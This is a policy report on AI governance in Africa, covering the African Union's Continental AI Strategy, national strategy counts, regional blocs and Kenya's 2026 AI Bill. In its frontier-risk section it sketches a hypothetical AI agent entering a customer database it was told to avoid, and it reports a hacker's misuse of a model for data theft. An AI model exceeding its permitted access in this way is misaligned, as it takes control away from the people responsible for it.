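# Soft law and corporate codes in African AI governance

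## Soft law, company codes and Africa's place in AI

African governments steer artificial intelligence mainly through documents that no court can enforce. The broadest is the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. Individual states have added strategies, policies and ethics charters, and company boards follow voluntary governance codes. Laws covering AI as a whole are still rare worldwide. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found six economies outside the European Union that had enacted one, none of them in Africa, though Kenya and Nigeria both have bills.

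These countries also mostly use AI systems rather than make them. The firms with the most influence over the technology are based in other jurisdictions, which limits what any African text, binding or not, can achieve.

### Soft law and hard law

Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties in force, which a court or regulator can enforce against whoever breaks them. Governments and international bodies also issue soft law, which Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* defines as non-binding norms, principles and guidelines that aim to influence behaviour but lack direct legal enforcement.

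The quickest way to tell hard law from soft law is to ask what happens to someone who ignores the text. In 2023 Senegal's data protection commission used its statutory powers to reject a company's request to monitor staff with facial recognition. *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a framework of ethical principles, approved in November 2026, to guide the country's strategy for 2026 to 2030. A court cannot penalise a firm that disregards those principles but breaks no other rule. Cabinet approval gives a document political weight but does not change its legal status, and a bill before parliament is not yet hard law either.

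A text of this sort can still change what people do, and it usually does so by one of four routes.

Soft law can set the agenda. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. More than 40 countries have endorsed them, and national strategies cite them. By 2025, Pasqua notes, the OECD's own database held over 900 national policies and initiatives in line with the principles, from more than 80 countries. This is good evidence of a shared vocabulary but weaker evidence of influence, since some of those governments would have written much the same words anyway.

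A national AI strategy can steer budgets even though it appropriates no money. A ministry can more easily get treasury funding when the cabinet has already approved the purpose, and a donor can pick projects from the government's own list. Kenya's strategy and its roadmap, for instance, set a target of more than 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027, according to Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*. Officials can cite such a target when they request funding, but they may not receive it. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, government representatives from 12 African countries discussed tight budgets and falling aid among the obstacles to carrying out their strategies.

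Soft law can shape later statutes. An EU expert group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the duties on transparency and accountability in the EU's AI Act of 2024 derive from them. Drafters prefer concepts that ministries and companies have already debated. The African Union's text may also shape later law. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the text as non-binding groundwork for a binding regional instrument.

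Soft law can also give courts a standard of care. When a patient sues a hospital for negligence, the judge asks what a reasonable hospital would have done, and published guidance helps answer that. Suppose a health ministry has advised doctors to check every AI diagnosis, but a hospital lets the software decide alone. The guidance is not binding, so the hospital is not liable for breaching it, but it may be liable for negligence, and the patient can use the guidance as evidence. This requires a claimant with a lawyer and a judge who accepts the guidance as a fair picture of good practice.

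None of the four can force anyone to comply, so they depend on reputation, public scrutiny and a firm's internal discipline. Pasqua concedes that firms and states may ignore soft law when commercial or political pressure is strong enough.

### Corporate governance codes and developers' own policies

A corporate governance code is a form of soft law that sets out principles on how directors should run a company, which risks they should oversee and what they should tell shareholders and the public. Following it is usually voluntary, but a statute or a stock exchange may require companies to disclose how they have applied it. A listed company under such a requirement may depart from the code but must disclose that it has done so. South Africa's King V is a code of this kind. It came out on 31 October 2025 and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026.

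AI developers' own codes are easily confused with corporate governance codes. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Standard, and IBM has an internal ethics board. In these cases the company writes the rules, applies them to its own products and can change them at will. A corporate governance code comes from outside the company and covers companies of every kind, most of which will never train an AI model.

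If a bank in Johannesburg buys an American model to answer customers' questions, King V covers how the bank's directors oversee the purchase. The developer's policy covers what the model will refuse to do and how the developer tested it before sale. The directors have no part in writing that policy, and the bank's customers are even further removed from it. The World Bank says that the choices of a small group of AI providers disproportionately affect rights and safety around the world. It also warns of "ethics washing", where a company adopts standards on paper without building safeguards to match.

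### Who builds the models and who uses them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Bank uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts a model as frontier if, on release, it ranked among the ten that had used the most computing power in training. By that measure the United States accounts for 71.3 per cent of frontier models, the United Kingdom for 7 per cent, and Canada and China for 4.7 per cent each. The World Bank's chart names no African country, so any African share falls within the 4.4 per cent for "other countries". Because the tally covers many years and ranks models by computing power rather than performance, it probably understates China's present position. China's share of AI models of all kinds is 24 per cent.

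Cost explains much of this. The hardware for one American supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated $7 billion or more by June 2025. Meanwhile, the price of using a model that performs at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. A government with little to spend will buy or borrow models rather than build them. The National (2026) reported that the World Bank's researchers do not think building frontier models is a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries.

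Computing power is even scarcer. Low-income countries held less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity in mid-2025 and accounted for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use, according to World Bank figures in People Daily's *Will AI make Kenya's youth rich or redundant*. The low-income group includes many African states but excludes Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where much of the continent's computing is located, so these figures do not measure Africa as a whole. Okolo and Raji give a cruder indicator for the whole continent, where 37 per cent of people are online, compared with 67 per cent worldwide.

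This dependence is evident in how poorly AI products handle African languages. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, but developers train their models mostly on English. ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 per cent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria. Large language models scored on average about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French.

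Some African countries are more than customers for AI. Egypt has built Karnak, an Arabic model for public services, and Nigeria has Atlas, which covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. Neither model competes at the frontier, but their governments don't need them to. African countries also supply raw materials for AI hardware. In 2025, mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda, Nigeria and Ethiopia produced about 85 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors inside advanced chips.

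### How many African states have an AI strategy

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists seventeen of the African Union's 55 members with an adopted national AI strategy as of April 2026. Seventeen is therefore the best minimum estimate for December 2026. Mauritius was first, in 2018, and nine of the seventeen adopted theirs in 2024 or 2025. Lesotho is also listed among the countries still drafting a strategy, so the count could be sixteen.

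News since April has not clearly changed the total. Libya launched a strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*), but the OECD had already counted Libya. According to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026), Gabon was still finalising its draft at the end of November.

South Africa, the continent's largest economy, does not appear on the World Bank's map of AI strategies because its government withdrew a national AI policy in April (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*). In November, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised a national AI action plan within 90 days (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*).

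Older counts differ because they cover different things. For mid-2025, Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries, including those with draft policies, while iAfrica, a news site, reported nine with formal strategies and nine more developing them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found 15 national documents: 12 strategies and three policies. They define a strategy as a road map for getting economic value out of AI, and a policy as something more specific. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* repeats these definitions.

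Most governments have chosen to write road maps, which are mostly about putting AI to use. The Carnegie Endowment found that these road maps stress agriculture, government services and health.

### Frontier risk

Frontier risk is severe harm that grows with the capability of frontier AI. Its three kinds are large-scale misuse, loss of human control and extreme concentration of power.

Large-scale misuse means deliberately using a capable model to do great damage. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story the World Bank cites, that a hacker had used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to steal a trove of sensitive Mexican data. Theft of government data is older than AI, but the worry is that each better model lets people with less skill do more of it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, from general release because of its hacking ability.

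Loss of human control means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot easily stop or reverse. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to stay out of a customer database, and the agent might get in anyway because the data makes its task easier. That failure would be small and probably fixable, but the same behavior in a more capable system with more access would be harder to contain. According to the World Bank, Kazakhstan's AI law follows the EU's risk tiers and also classifies systems by autonomy, with extra obligations for highly autonomous ones.

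Extreme concentration of power means a few companies or governments gaining such an advantage from AI that nobody else can check them. The evidence from 2026 includes the World Bank's figure for the projected capital spending of five American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which is about $775 billion for the year. South Africa's economy produced about $427 billion in 2025. Investment and national output measure different things, and spending is not the same as power, but the boards of a few companies are deciding what AI infrastructure everyone else will be able to rent.

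People who advise African governments disagree about how much AI's risks should concern those governments. Tombe (2026) argues in *Priorities for Africa* that the continent is more exposed to harm from AI than others but has little infrastructure or influence. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, tells developing countries in the foreword to the Bank's report to let rich countries worry about whether AI will one day doom humanity.

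### Import, adapt, ignore

Three labels make it possible to compare how documents treat foreign concerns. A document imports a concern if it takes it over nearly unchanged. It adapts the concern if it changes it to suit African conditions, for example by changing who carries the duty or which harm the duty addresses. It ignores the concern if it has no passage or duty on it. Each label applies to one concern at a time, so a single strategy might import concerns about misuse, adapt those about concentration of power and ignore those about loss of control.

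Suppose people worry that a powerful model may help criminals and think somebody should test for this beforehand. Three invented clauses show the difference.

- **Import:** "A provider of a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations shall assess and reduce systemic risk." The threshold is the one in the EU's AI Act. In a country where no company trains such models, the clause has no local firm to bind, and a foreign one may not notice it.
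- **Adapt:** "A bank, mobile-money operator or ministry shall, before it puts a foreign model into service, test in its customers' languages whether the model assists fraud." The worry is the same, but the duty now falls on an organisation that a national regulator can reach.
- **Ignore:** "The Ministry shall promote the use of advanced AI models in farming, health and education." There is nothing wrong with this clause. The document earns the label only if the rest of it is equally silent about misuse.

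Imported rules can be useful. Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation closely mirrored the EU's, and iAfrica credits it with kick-starting public awareness of privacy, though analysts fault its weak enforcement and its neglect of local priorities such as children's rights. The World Bank borrows the term "isomorphic mimicry" for the bad kind of copying, in which a state adopts another country's best practice without the capacity to enforce it. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, by Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, describes a related problem, that governments are developing many of the continent's AI strategies and ethics frameworks without asking whether they suit local conditions or whether officials could carry them out. The paper recommends starting from rules that already work nearby, such as the procedures banks use to manage their models.

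## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

### How the AU wrote it

In 2019 African ministers for communication and information technology met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked African Union (AU) member states to form a working group on AI, whose tasks included studying a common African position. The same committee of ministers approved an outline for a strategy in November 2023. The Executive Council, which normally consists of the member states' foreign ministers, endorsed the outline and told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to speed up drafting the strategy.

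According to the African Union, the Commission set up a working group of member states and pan-African organisations and held online consultations in April 2024. KICTANet (2024), a Kenyan technology policy network, circulated the invitation. The first two sessions lasted an hour and three-quarters each, and written comments were due six days after the first session. A draft followed in May. The ICT ministers approved the text in June at an online meeting of more than 130 government representatives and experts, according to Biometric Update's *African Union adopts AI strategy to streamline continental digital transformation efforts*. The Executive Council adopted it about five weeks later, at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024.

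UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, helped fund the strategy's development. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credit its "Technical and Financial support". In the final *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission thanks UNESCO only for technical support and does not explain the change. UNESCO's influence on the content is clear, because the strategy recommends several of its tools by name, including its Ethical Impact Assessment.

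Outside researchers also helped draft the strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024) states that the center's chief executive, Rachel Adams, and a colleague were deeply involved. But the acknowledgements also name officials from five African regional blocs and several AU bodies, so the strategy was not a foreign product.

### Why it binds no member state

AU treaties, such as the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, bind the states that ratify them. The AU adopted the convention in 2014, but it entered into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. Akana and King’ori point out in *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy* that having only 15 ratifications among 55 members has limited the convention's influence.

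The AI strategy has no ratification procedure and no penalties. It affects citizens only through domestication, the AU's term for a member state turning a continental text into its own policy or law. The strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for this, which they are expected to meet by writing national AI strategies. Those are usually soft law as well, so a recommendation can appear in both the continental and national strategies and still not be enforceable in court.

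The advantage of a strategy over a treaty was speed. The Malabo Convention took nine years to gain legal force, while the AI strategy went from approved outline to adoption in eight months and covers all 55 members. The AU still supports the convention. According to UNOAU, the UN's office to the AU, the AU's Peace and Security Council urged states at a session on AI to ratify it and to develop AI strategies.

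### Focus areas and action areas

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: benefits, capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation. The main text adds governance as a sixth. The strategy's fifteen action areas fit under these headings.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | AI governance systems and regulation, both regional and national |
| Benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors such as farming, health and education; AI in private companies; support for start-ups |
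| Capabilities | Data and computing infrastructure; reliable information and media literacy; skills; research and innovation |
| Risks | Ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | Public and private investment in AI |
| Cooperation | Cooperation within Africa; an African part in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |

Eight of the strategy's fifteen action areas are about using AI or building the means to use it, and two are directly about risk. This is a crude measure, but the text has the same emphasis. It mostly describes present risks, such as biased systems, disinformation, job losses and the misuse of indigenous knowledge, and mentions existential risk only as a subject for global debate.

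The strategy's economic case for adopting AI is weak. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculates that Africa would gain $110 billion to $220 billion if it captured 5 per cent. It gives no reason to expect 5 per cent, and concedes that evidence on AI's impact in Africa is lacking. The strategy also wrongly describes AI's possible contribution of $1.5 trillion as "6% of the continent's GDP". Elsewhere it puts Africa's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make the contribution 44 per cent.

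The strategy's first governance recommendation is to use existing hard law. It lists statutes on data protection, consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and calls putting them fully into practice "a crucial first step". It then recommends that governments look for gaps, such as missing protections for gig workers or approval rules for AI in medical devices. Akana and King'ori note that most African countries have at least some of these statutes, and that the data protection agencies of Morocco and Senegal have already acted against facial recognition.

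### What the AU asks of others and of itself

The Commission has the longest list of tasks. The AU wants it to write a five-year implementation plan, arrange African-led research on AI's risks, host an annual conference on AI safety and security, set up an expert group on peace and security, and find funding.

Under the strategy, member states are to write national strategies, train and keep AI specialists, declare AI a national priority, and support start-ups. They are also to develop rules to address the safety and security problems of advanced AI systems.

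The AU asks companies only to invest in AI solutions, working closely with innovators, and to help build Africa's datasets, computing power, skills and research. Neither request covers testing a product, disclosing its use or handling complaints. The strategy includes impact assessments and public registers of AI systems but leaves these to governments. A bank's directors, for example, would find almost no guidance in it on how to supervise AI.

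The AU also asks donors to support AI in fields such as farming, health and education, and to help states build data, computing power and skills. Yet the strategy says that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". This position is awkward because UNESCO helped to fund the strategy.

### From a recommendation to a ministry's tender

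The AU strategy leaves much of the work to national officials. For example, it calls for "regulatory standards for the public procurement of AI systems" to make AI fair and inclusive, but does not specify who should write the standards or what they should contain.

Suppose a health ministry wants software that ranks waiting patients by urgency, and a foreign company sells it through a local reseller. To follow the recommendation, the government would have to do roughly this:

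1. The cabinet includes the commitment in the national AI strategy. The ministry can still buy whatever it likes.
2. The procurement authority puts the commitment into the rules or standard tender documents that every ministry must use. The soft law now becomes hard law, because a losing bidder can usually challenge a contract award that broke the rules.
3. Before inviting bids, the ministry assesses whom the software could harm. The AU recommends such assessments both before and after a system goes into use.
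4. The ministry sets conditions in the tender. Bidders might have to show that the software works on local patients and in the languages nurses use, explain how it ranks people, protect medical records and report failures.
5. The ministry enters the software in a public register. The AU's version would list the systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain.
6. After some months, the ministry repeats the assessment and cancels the contract if the results are bad.

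The strategy outlines steps 3 and 5, and each country must work out most of the rest. Step 4 is the hardest because the reseller may know little about the model, the ministry may have nobody who can check the bidder's evidence, and the foreign company may not care about losing one small customer. If twenty governments used the same tender clause, the company would have more reason to cooperate. The AU proposes model regulations and laws that states can adapt, and a model tender clause would probably be quicker to write than either.

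The strategy also recommends "innovation-friendly procurement processes", starting with small experiments. It does not explain how to combine the two recommendations, but an official could follow both by letting a clinic try the software under supervision and requiring the full assessment before a national rollout.

### Timetable and monitoring

The AU set aside 2024 for preparation. Phase one, in 2025 and 2026, covers national strategies, governance frameworks, fundraising, training, and the creation of the advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027. In phase two, from 2028 to 2030, the AU and its members are to carry out the core projects.

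The AU plans to monitor progress through an African AI readiness index, a web platform with a public dashboard, and member states' reports on their budgets, funding and targets. Regional AI observatories, which are research bodies, are to supply data.

The index is supposed to measure each state's progress in the priority areas of its own national strategy. But 38 of the AU's 55 members had not adopted a national strategy by April 2026, so the index would have nothing to measure in most member states. The continental strategy also sets almost no numerical targets. The 2027 reviewers will be able to check whether a board or a conference exists, but they will have no agreed figure for, for example, how many hospitals should be using AI safely.

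UNESCO has its own readiness assessment, which covers infrastructure, connectivity, skills and regulation. UNESCO (2025) reported that it was in use in 22 African states. The AU could use those results instead of carrying out a new assessment, but it would then be judging its progress by another organisation's standards.

### What the AU has delivered by December 2026

Phase one ends this month, and national strategies were its main product. The AU's text of July 2024 named six countries with stand-alone AI strategies, and the total has since risen to about seventeen. Not all of that growth is due to the AU, because its text also named ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, that were already working on AI policies. Akana and King’ori found that many existing national strategies shared the AU's principles even though most predated its text. Whitehead reports that Gabon's officials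 reviewed their draft with development partners, so donors are shaping national texts as well.

The AU's own tasks have a mixed record.

The African Union has an expert group on AI, peace and security. According to the AU's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, its members come from Africa's regions, AU departments, UN bodies and think tanks. They serve four-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and report every six months. Their subjects include early warning of conflict, cybersecurity, misinformation and the ethics of military AI. Amani Africa, a think tank that follows the Peace and Security Council, listed the group's chair, Samson Itodo, among the speakers at the Council's ministerial session on AI on 16 April 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

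The AU created the group after a meeting of its Peace and Security Council, whose secretariat also serves the group. The group probably got started because a permanent body was waiting for its reports. The Council's April session produced a three-page *Communiqué* (2026), which, as Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* recounts, called for AI governance frameworks or charters that respect international humanitarian law and meaningful human control. The communiqué is also soft law, and Digital Policy Alert's *Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a technology policy database, classes it as a declaration.

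An African Union statement carried by Future Media News (2025) in April 2025 says the AU is already helping states through the five-year implementation plan. The plan's text does not appear to be public, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold the Commission to it. The statement gives one checkable figure, that 22 of 35 interested countries were receiving AU technical support on data policy. The plan is separate from the *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025–2030*, published by AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency.

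The readiness index was still a plan in May 2026, according to the OECD's database entry on the AU's strategy, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

The AU was due to create an advisory board in phase one to advise the Commission and member states on AI governance. The board's creation is unconfirmed. The peace and security group has a similar name but a different job, so it is not evidence that the board exists.

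**Annual conference on AI safety and security.** The closest known event is a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025, which drew participants from more than 40 African countries. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) shows that speakers focused on computing power, skills, data and funding. One AU commissioner complained that four countries had received over 83 per cent of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. The organisers planned another dialogue for February 2026, but one with the same agenda would only partly fulfil the promise of a safety conference.

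The AU promised to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety that would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems and critical infrastructure. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes a new centre meant to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments. This centre could be a candidate, but any AU designation is unconfirmed. It is separate from the African AI safety institute that some researchers propose.

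The ethics board is the most ambitious of the proposed bodies, and its status is also unconfirmed. It would review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale AI systems with significant effects on African societies. But the foreign companies building most such systems have no legal duty to apply, and the board could not stop a company that went ahead without applying. It might have more influence over African universities and donor-funded projects, because funders could make its approval a condition of their grants.

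The strategy promises a financing plan, a regional fund and two forums on financing by 2030. The total raised so far is unconfirmed. The clearest agreement is a memorandum of understanding on AI, digital and cloud infrastructure that the Commission signed with Google on 17 February 2026, which the African Union (2026) describes as guided by the strategy. A memorandum of understanding usually commits neither side to spend anything, and Google has a commercial interest in African governments using its cloud services. The agreement is hardly the African-led investment that the AU said it wanted, though that doesn't make it a bad deal.

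### The Africa Declaration on AI

The first Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 and 4 April 2025, produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The Point reports that 49 African countries endorsed it, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development.

The declaration affirms the vision in the AU's strategy and is no more binding. Its main political contribution was the number of governments that signed it, almost three times as many as have adopted a national strategy. Signing is much easier than writing and funding a strategy, so the signatures are evidence of goodwill more than of capacity.

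It also set a target of $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund, to draw on public, private and philanthropic money, whereas the strategy has no financial target. Even if fully raised, the fund would equal about 8 per cent of what five American technology firms were expected to invest in 2026 alone.

### Regional communities

Regional economic communities, blocs of neighbouring countries that cooperate on trade and other matters, form a level between the AU and its member states. The AU expects them to help states find gaps in their laws, hold regional forums and encourage investment.

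The East African Community (EAC) has eight members, including Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Whitehead (2026), in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, reports that a draft EAC strategy was before ministers in mid-November. Unlike an act of the bloc's regional assembly, a strategy is not binding law.

The East African Community (EAC) ministers' handling of AI education shows how little the bloc requires of its members. The ministers approved a foundation module on AI for university students in every subject. According to The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026), they directed partner states only to consider adding it to degree programmes, so a government can comply without adopting it.

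The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 states, also wants to harmonise its members' AI policies, standards and regulations. In July it began consultations on national AI strategies, starting with Kenya and Zambia, according to *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026). Waitathu adds in *Comesa member states moot harmonised AI framework* that the frameworks are meant to cover the safe and responsible use of AI as well as its development.

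Further south, UNESCO brought seven countries together in 2022 to agree the Windhoek Statement, which recommends action on data, education and AI governance.

Regional texts could help with problems that the continental strategy is too general to solve. Neighbouring states could share a testing laboratory, for instance, or agree on one tender clause for medical software in Swahili. They also risk duplication. Akana and King'ori warn that rules on privacy, security and transparency already differ across the continent, and some countries belong to more than one bloc. Kenya belongs to both the EAC and COMESA, so its officials may soon have to reconcile two regional frameworks with both the AU's strategy and Kenya's own.

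## Kenya's AI strategy and the 2026 AI Bill

Kenya adopted soft law on AI and proposed hard law within a year. The government launched its national strategy on 27 March 2025, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). In February 2026 a senator published a Bill that would back AI rules with fines and prison terms. As of December 2026, the strategy remains government policy, while a Senate committee wants to shelve the Bill.

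### What the strategy contains

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) aims to make the country Africa's leading hub for building AI models and a heavy user of them. It has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Four "enablers" support them: governance, talent, investment, and a theme covering ethics, equity and inclusion.

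Under the infrastructure pillar, Kenya plans to build three AI-capable data centres and an AI chip factory within five years. The data pillar includes a national data policy and tighter rules on keeping Kenyans' data in the country. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, links these rules to fears of "data colonialism". The research pillar favours small models for local problems. It also includes free cloud credits and tools for 500 start-ups, and a review of procurement rules so that the state buys Kenyan AI products first.

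The governance theme matters most for safety. It has four objectives:

| Objective | Main projects | How the government will measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| One policy framework | National AI policy; national cybersecurity policy | Number of policies implemented |
| Risk and safety frameworks | Local ethical and safety standards; safety audits; a national AI risk and safety institute | Number of standards, policies and regulations adopted |
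| Adaptable law | Review of existing statutes; a "soft regulatory framework"; supervised trials of new products; an AI Act "as AI matures" | Number of laws reviewed and enacted |
| Cooperation | AI diplomacy; shared standards with other countries; public participation | Number of partnerships and of programmes to win public support |

The third row is an explicit plan to start with soft law and move to hard law later. None of the four objectives has a numerical target or a deadline. The OECD's database correctly records that Kenya has a monitoring mechanism with measurable indicators, but adopting one weak standard would count as progress on this measure.

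One indicator under the ethics theme is the number of reported incidents of unsafe AI, which the government wants to see fall. The number could be misleading because the government also plans a complaints channel, perhaps through the ombudsman, and a good channel would increase reports.

The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of implementing the strategy at KSh 152 billion (about $1.18 billion), or roughly $236 million a year over five years, and reports that the government has yet to resolve how to pay for it. The strategy's tables list projects, outcomes and indicators but have no column for cost or for the agency responsible. The government followed the strategy with an implementation roadmap in December 2025, but the roadmap does not provide the money. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion fund for AI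 projects across Africa, which would not cover the cost of Kenya's plan even if Kenya received all of it.

The chip factory is the least believable item in the strategy. A plant that makes advanced AI chips costs more than $10 billion, many times the reported cost of the whole strategy.

### Who paid for it and who wrote it

The European Union and Germany's development ministry paid for the strategy's production through a centre in Kenya run by GIZ, the German government's development agency. The acknowledgements also list Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry as supporters. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, managed the project and led the research. Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi, was the lead consultant.

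The participant lists at the back of the document show how far foreign influence reached. Of the 24 members of the working group, four came from GIZ and three from Kenya's own ICT ministry. Safaricom, the country's largest telecoms company, had two, and Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute had one each. Most of the others came from Kenyan companies, law firms and research bodies. The ministry held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee, and GIZ held the eighth. So donors funded and helped to draft the strategy, but Kenyan officials controlled the final text. CIPIT, which has since written favourably about the strategy, supplied its legal expert.

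Participants at three large workshops elected the working group. Consultants then ran interviews, focus groups, an online survey and town halls at innovation hubs in the counties. This work produced a list of eight public concerns, starting with job losses and the digital divide. The concern about job losses had little effect on the targets, because the employment indicators count new hires and employed AI specialists but not jobs lost.

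The Government of Kenya also published a draft for comment, the *Kenya National AI Strategy Draft for Public Validation* (2025), in January 2025. In one clear change from the draft, the final version's opening summary adds a commitment to data sovereignty, cybersecurity and ethical oversight between Kenya's ambitions and its plan for meeting them. The government did not explain who had asked for this. According to the strategy, participants at the two validation workshops "were largely in agreement" with the text, so the consultations probably shaped the list of themes more than they changed the draft.

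### What has come of the strategy

It is hard to name a project, budget or agency that exists only because of the strategy. The fibre programme with its 2027 target was already running and had connected all 47 counties. The strategy's health examples, a chatbot on pregnancy in local languages and a wider disease advisory system, were under consideration before the launch. The government plans to create an innovation fund out of the existing National Research Fund. The strategy usefully gathers scattered projects into one list for donors, though this is a smaller achievement than starting them.

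The national AI policy has been delayed. The government named it as an early milestone in 2025, but *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo) reports that Kenya was still moving towards one when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. The Senate committee's latest advice on the Bill also assumes that the policy is yet to come. Most other targets are due in 2030 or have no date, so they cannot be overdue yet.

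Work on cybersecurity is further along. The strategy calls for a task force on AI-specific threats. In December 2026 a government technical committee proposed a national framework against AI-enabled attacks, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). The proposal fits the strategy, but a rise in deepfakes before the August 2027 election could have prompted it even without the strategy. Kenya has not yet set up its planned AI risk and safety institute, though it belongs to the international network of such bodies.

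Kenyans are adopting AI in any case, more because of free chatbots and cheap phones than because of a government plan. Microsoft researchers put the country's AI use at 8.1 per cent in January 2026, a figure that Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* repeats. Ngugi's *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (2026), published on the technology site Techweez, describes a government building its AI policy through a Bill and tighter cybercrime law. Tax law, meanwhile, is working against adoption, as Techweez had reported a day earlier that the Finance Act 2026 was raising the cost of software and cloud services by 25 per cent. Start-ups pay this increase whether or not they get the cloud credits.

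### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Karen Nyamu, a senator from the governing party, sponsored the Bill because, in her view, Kenya's science and data protection statutes leave gaps, according to The Standard's *Senator Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. Two weeks before the Bill's publication, the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition, brought on the grounds that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality, according to iAfrica.

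The Bill would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the President would nominate one for Parliament's approval. The required qualifications include a master's degree and ten years' experience in a relevant field (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest*, 2026). The Commissioner could inspect premises and systems, demand records, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. The office could also accept grants and donations, which could allow the foreign donors who funded the strategy to fund the regulator too.

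The Bill sorts AI systems into four risk classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would ban systems that pose unacceptable risk but does not name any. The minister would decide later, by regulation and on the Commissioner's advice, which systems belong in each class. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists banned practices in the statute itself.

The bill defines high-risk AI in two ways that do not quite match. Clause 2 covers systems that pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or society, "as prescribed by regulations". Clause 25 covers systems used in critical sectors, including health, farming, finance, education and employment. A chatbot that reminds patients of appointments would not be high-risk under Clause 2 but might be under Clause 25. A business could not tell which definition applied until the regulations came out. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence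 Bill, 2026* (2026) treats this flexibility as a strength because the rules could keep up with the technology.

**Duties before and after deployment.** The law firm Oraro reproduces the clauses with comments in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*. Before putting a high-risk system into use, its provider or deployer must:

- assess the risks and reduce them, with human oversight among the measures;
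- assess the effect on human rights;
- make sure that people can trace and explain how the system reaches its decisions.

Afterwards the provider or deployer must keep records of data inputs, training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years. The Bill does not specify which of them must keep which records. This is a problem for deployers, which use systems that providers develop, because a clinic or small lender that buys a foreign model will never see its training data.

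Some duties apply to AI systems of every class. Providers and deployers must tell people what a system is for, what its limits are, how far it is automated and what they have done about bias. If a system is likely to affect jobs, they must also assess how many and help with retraining.

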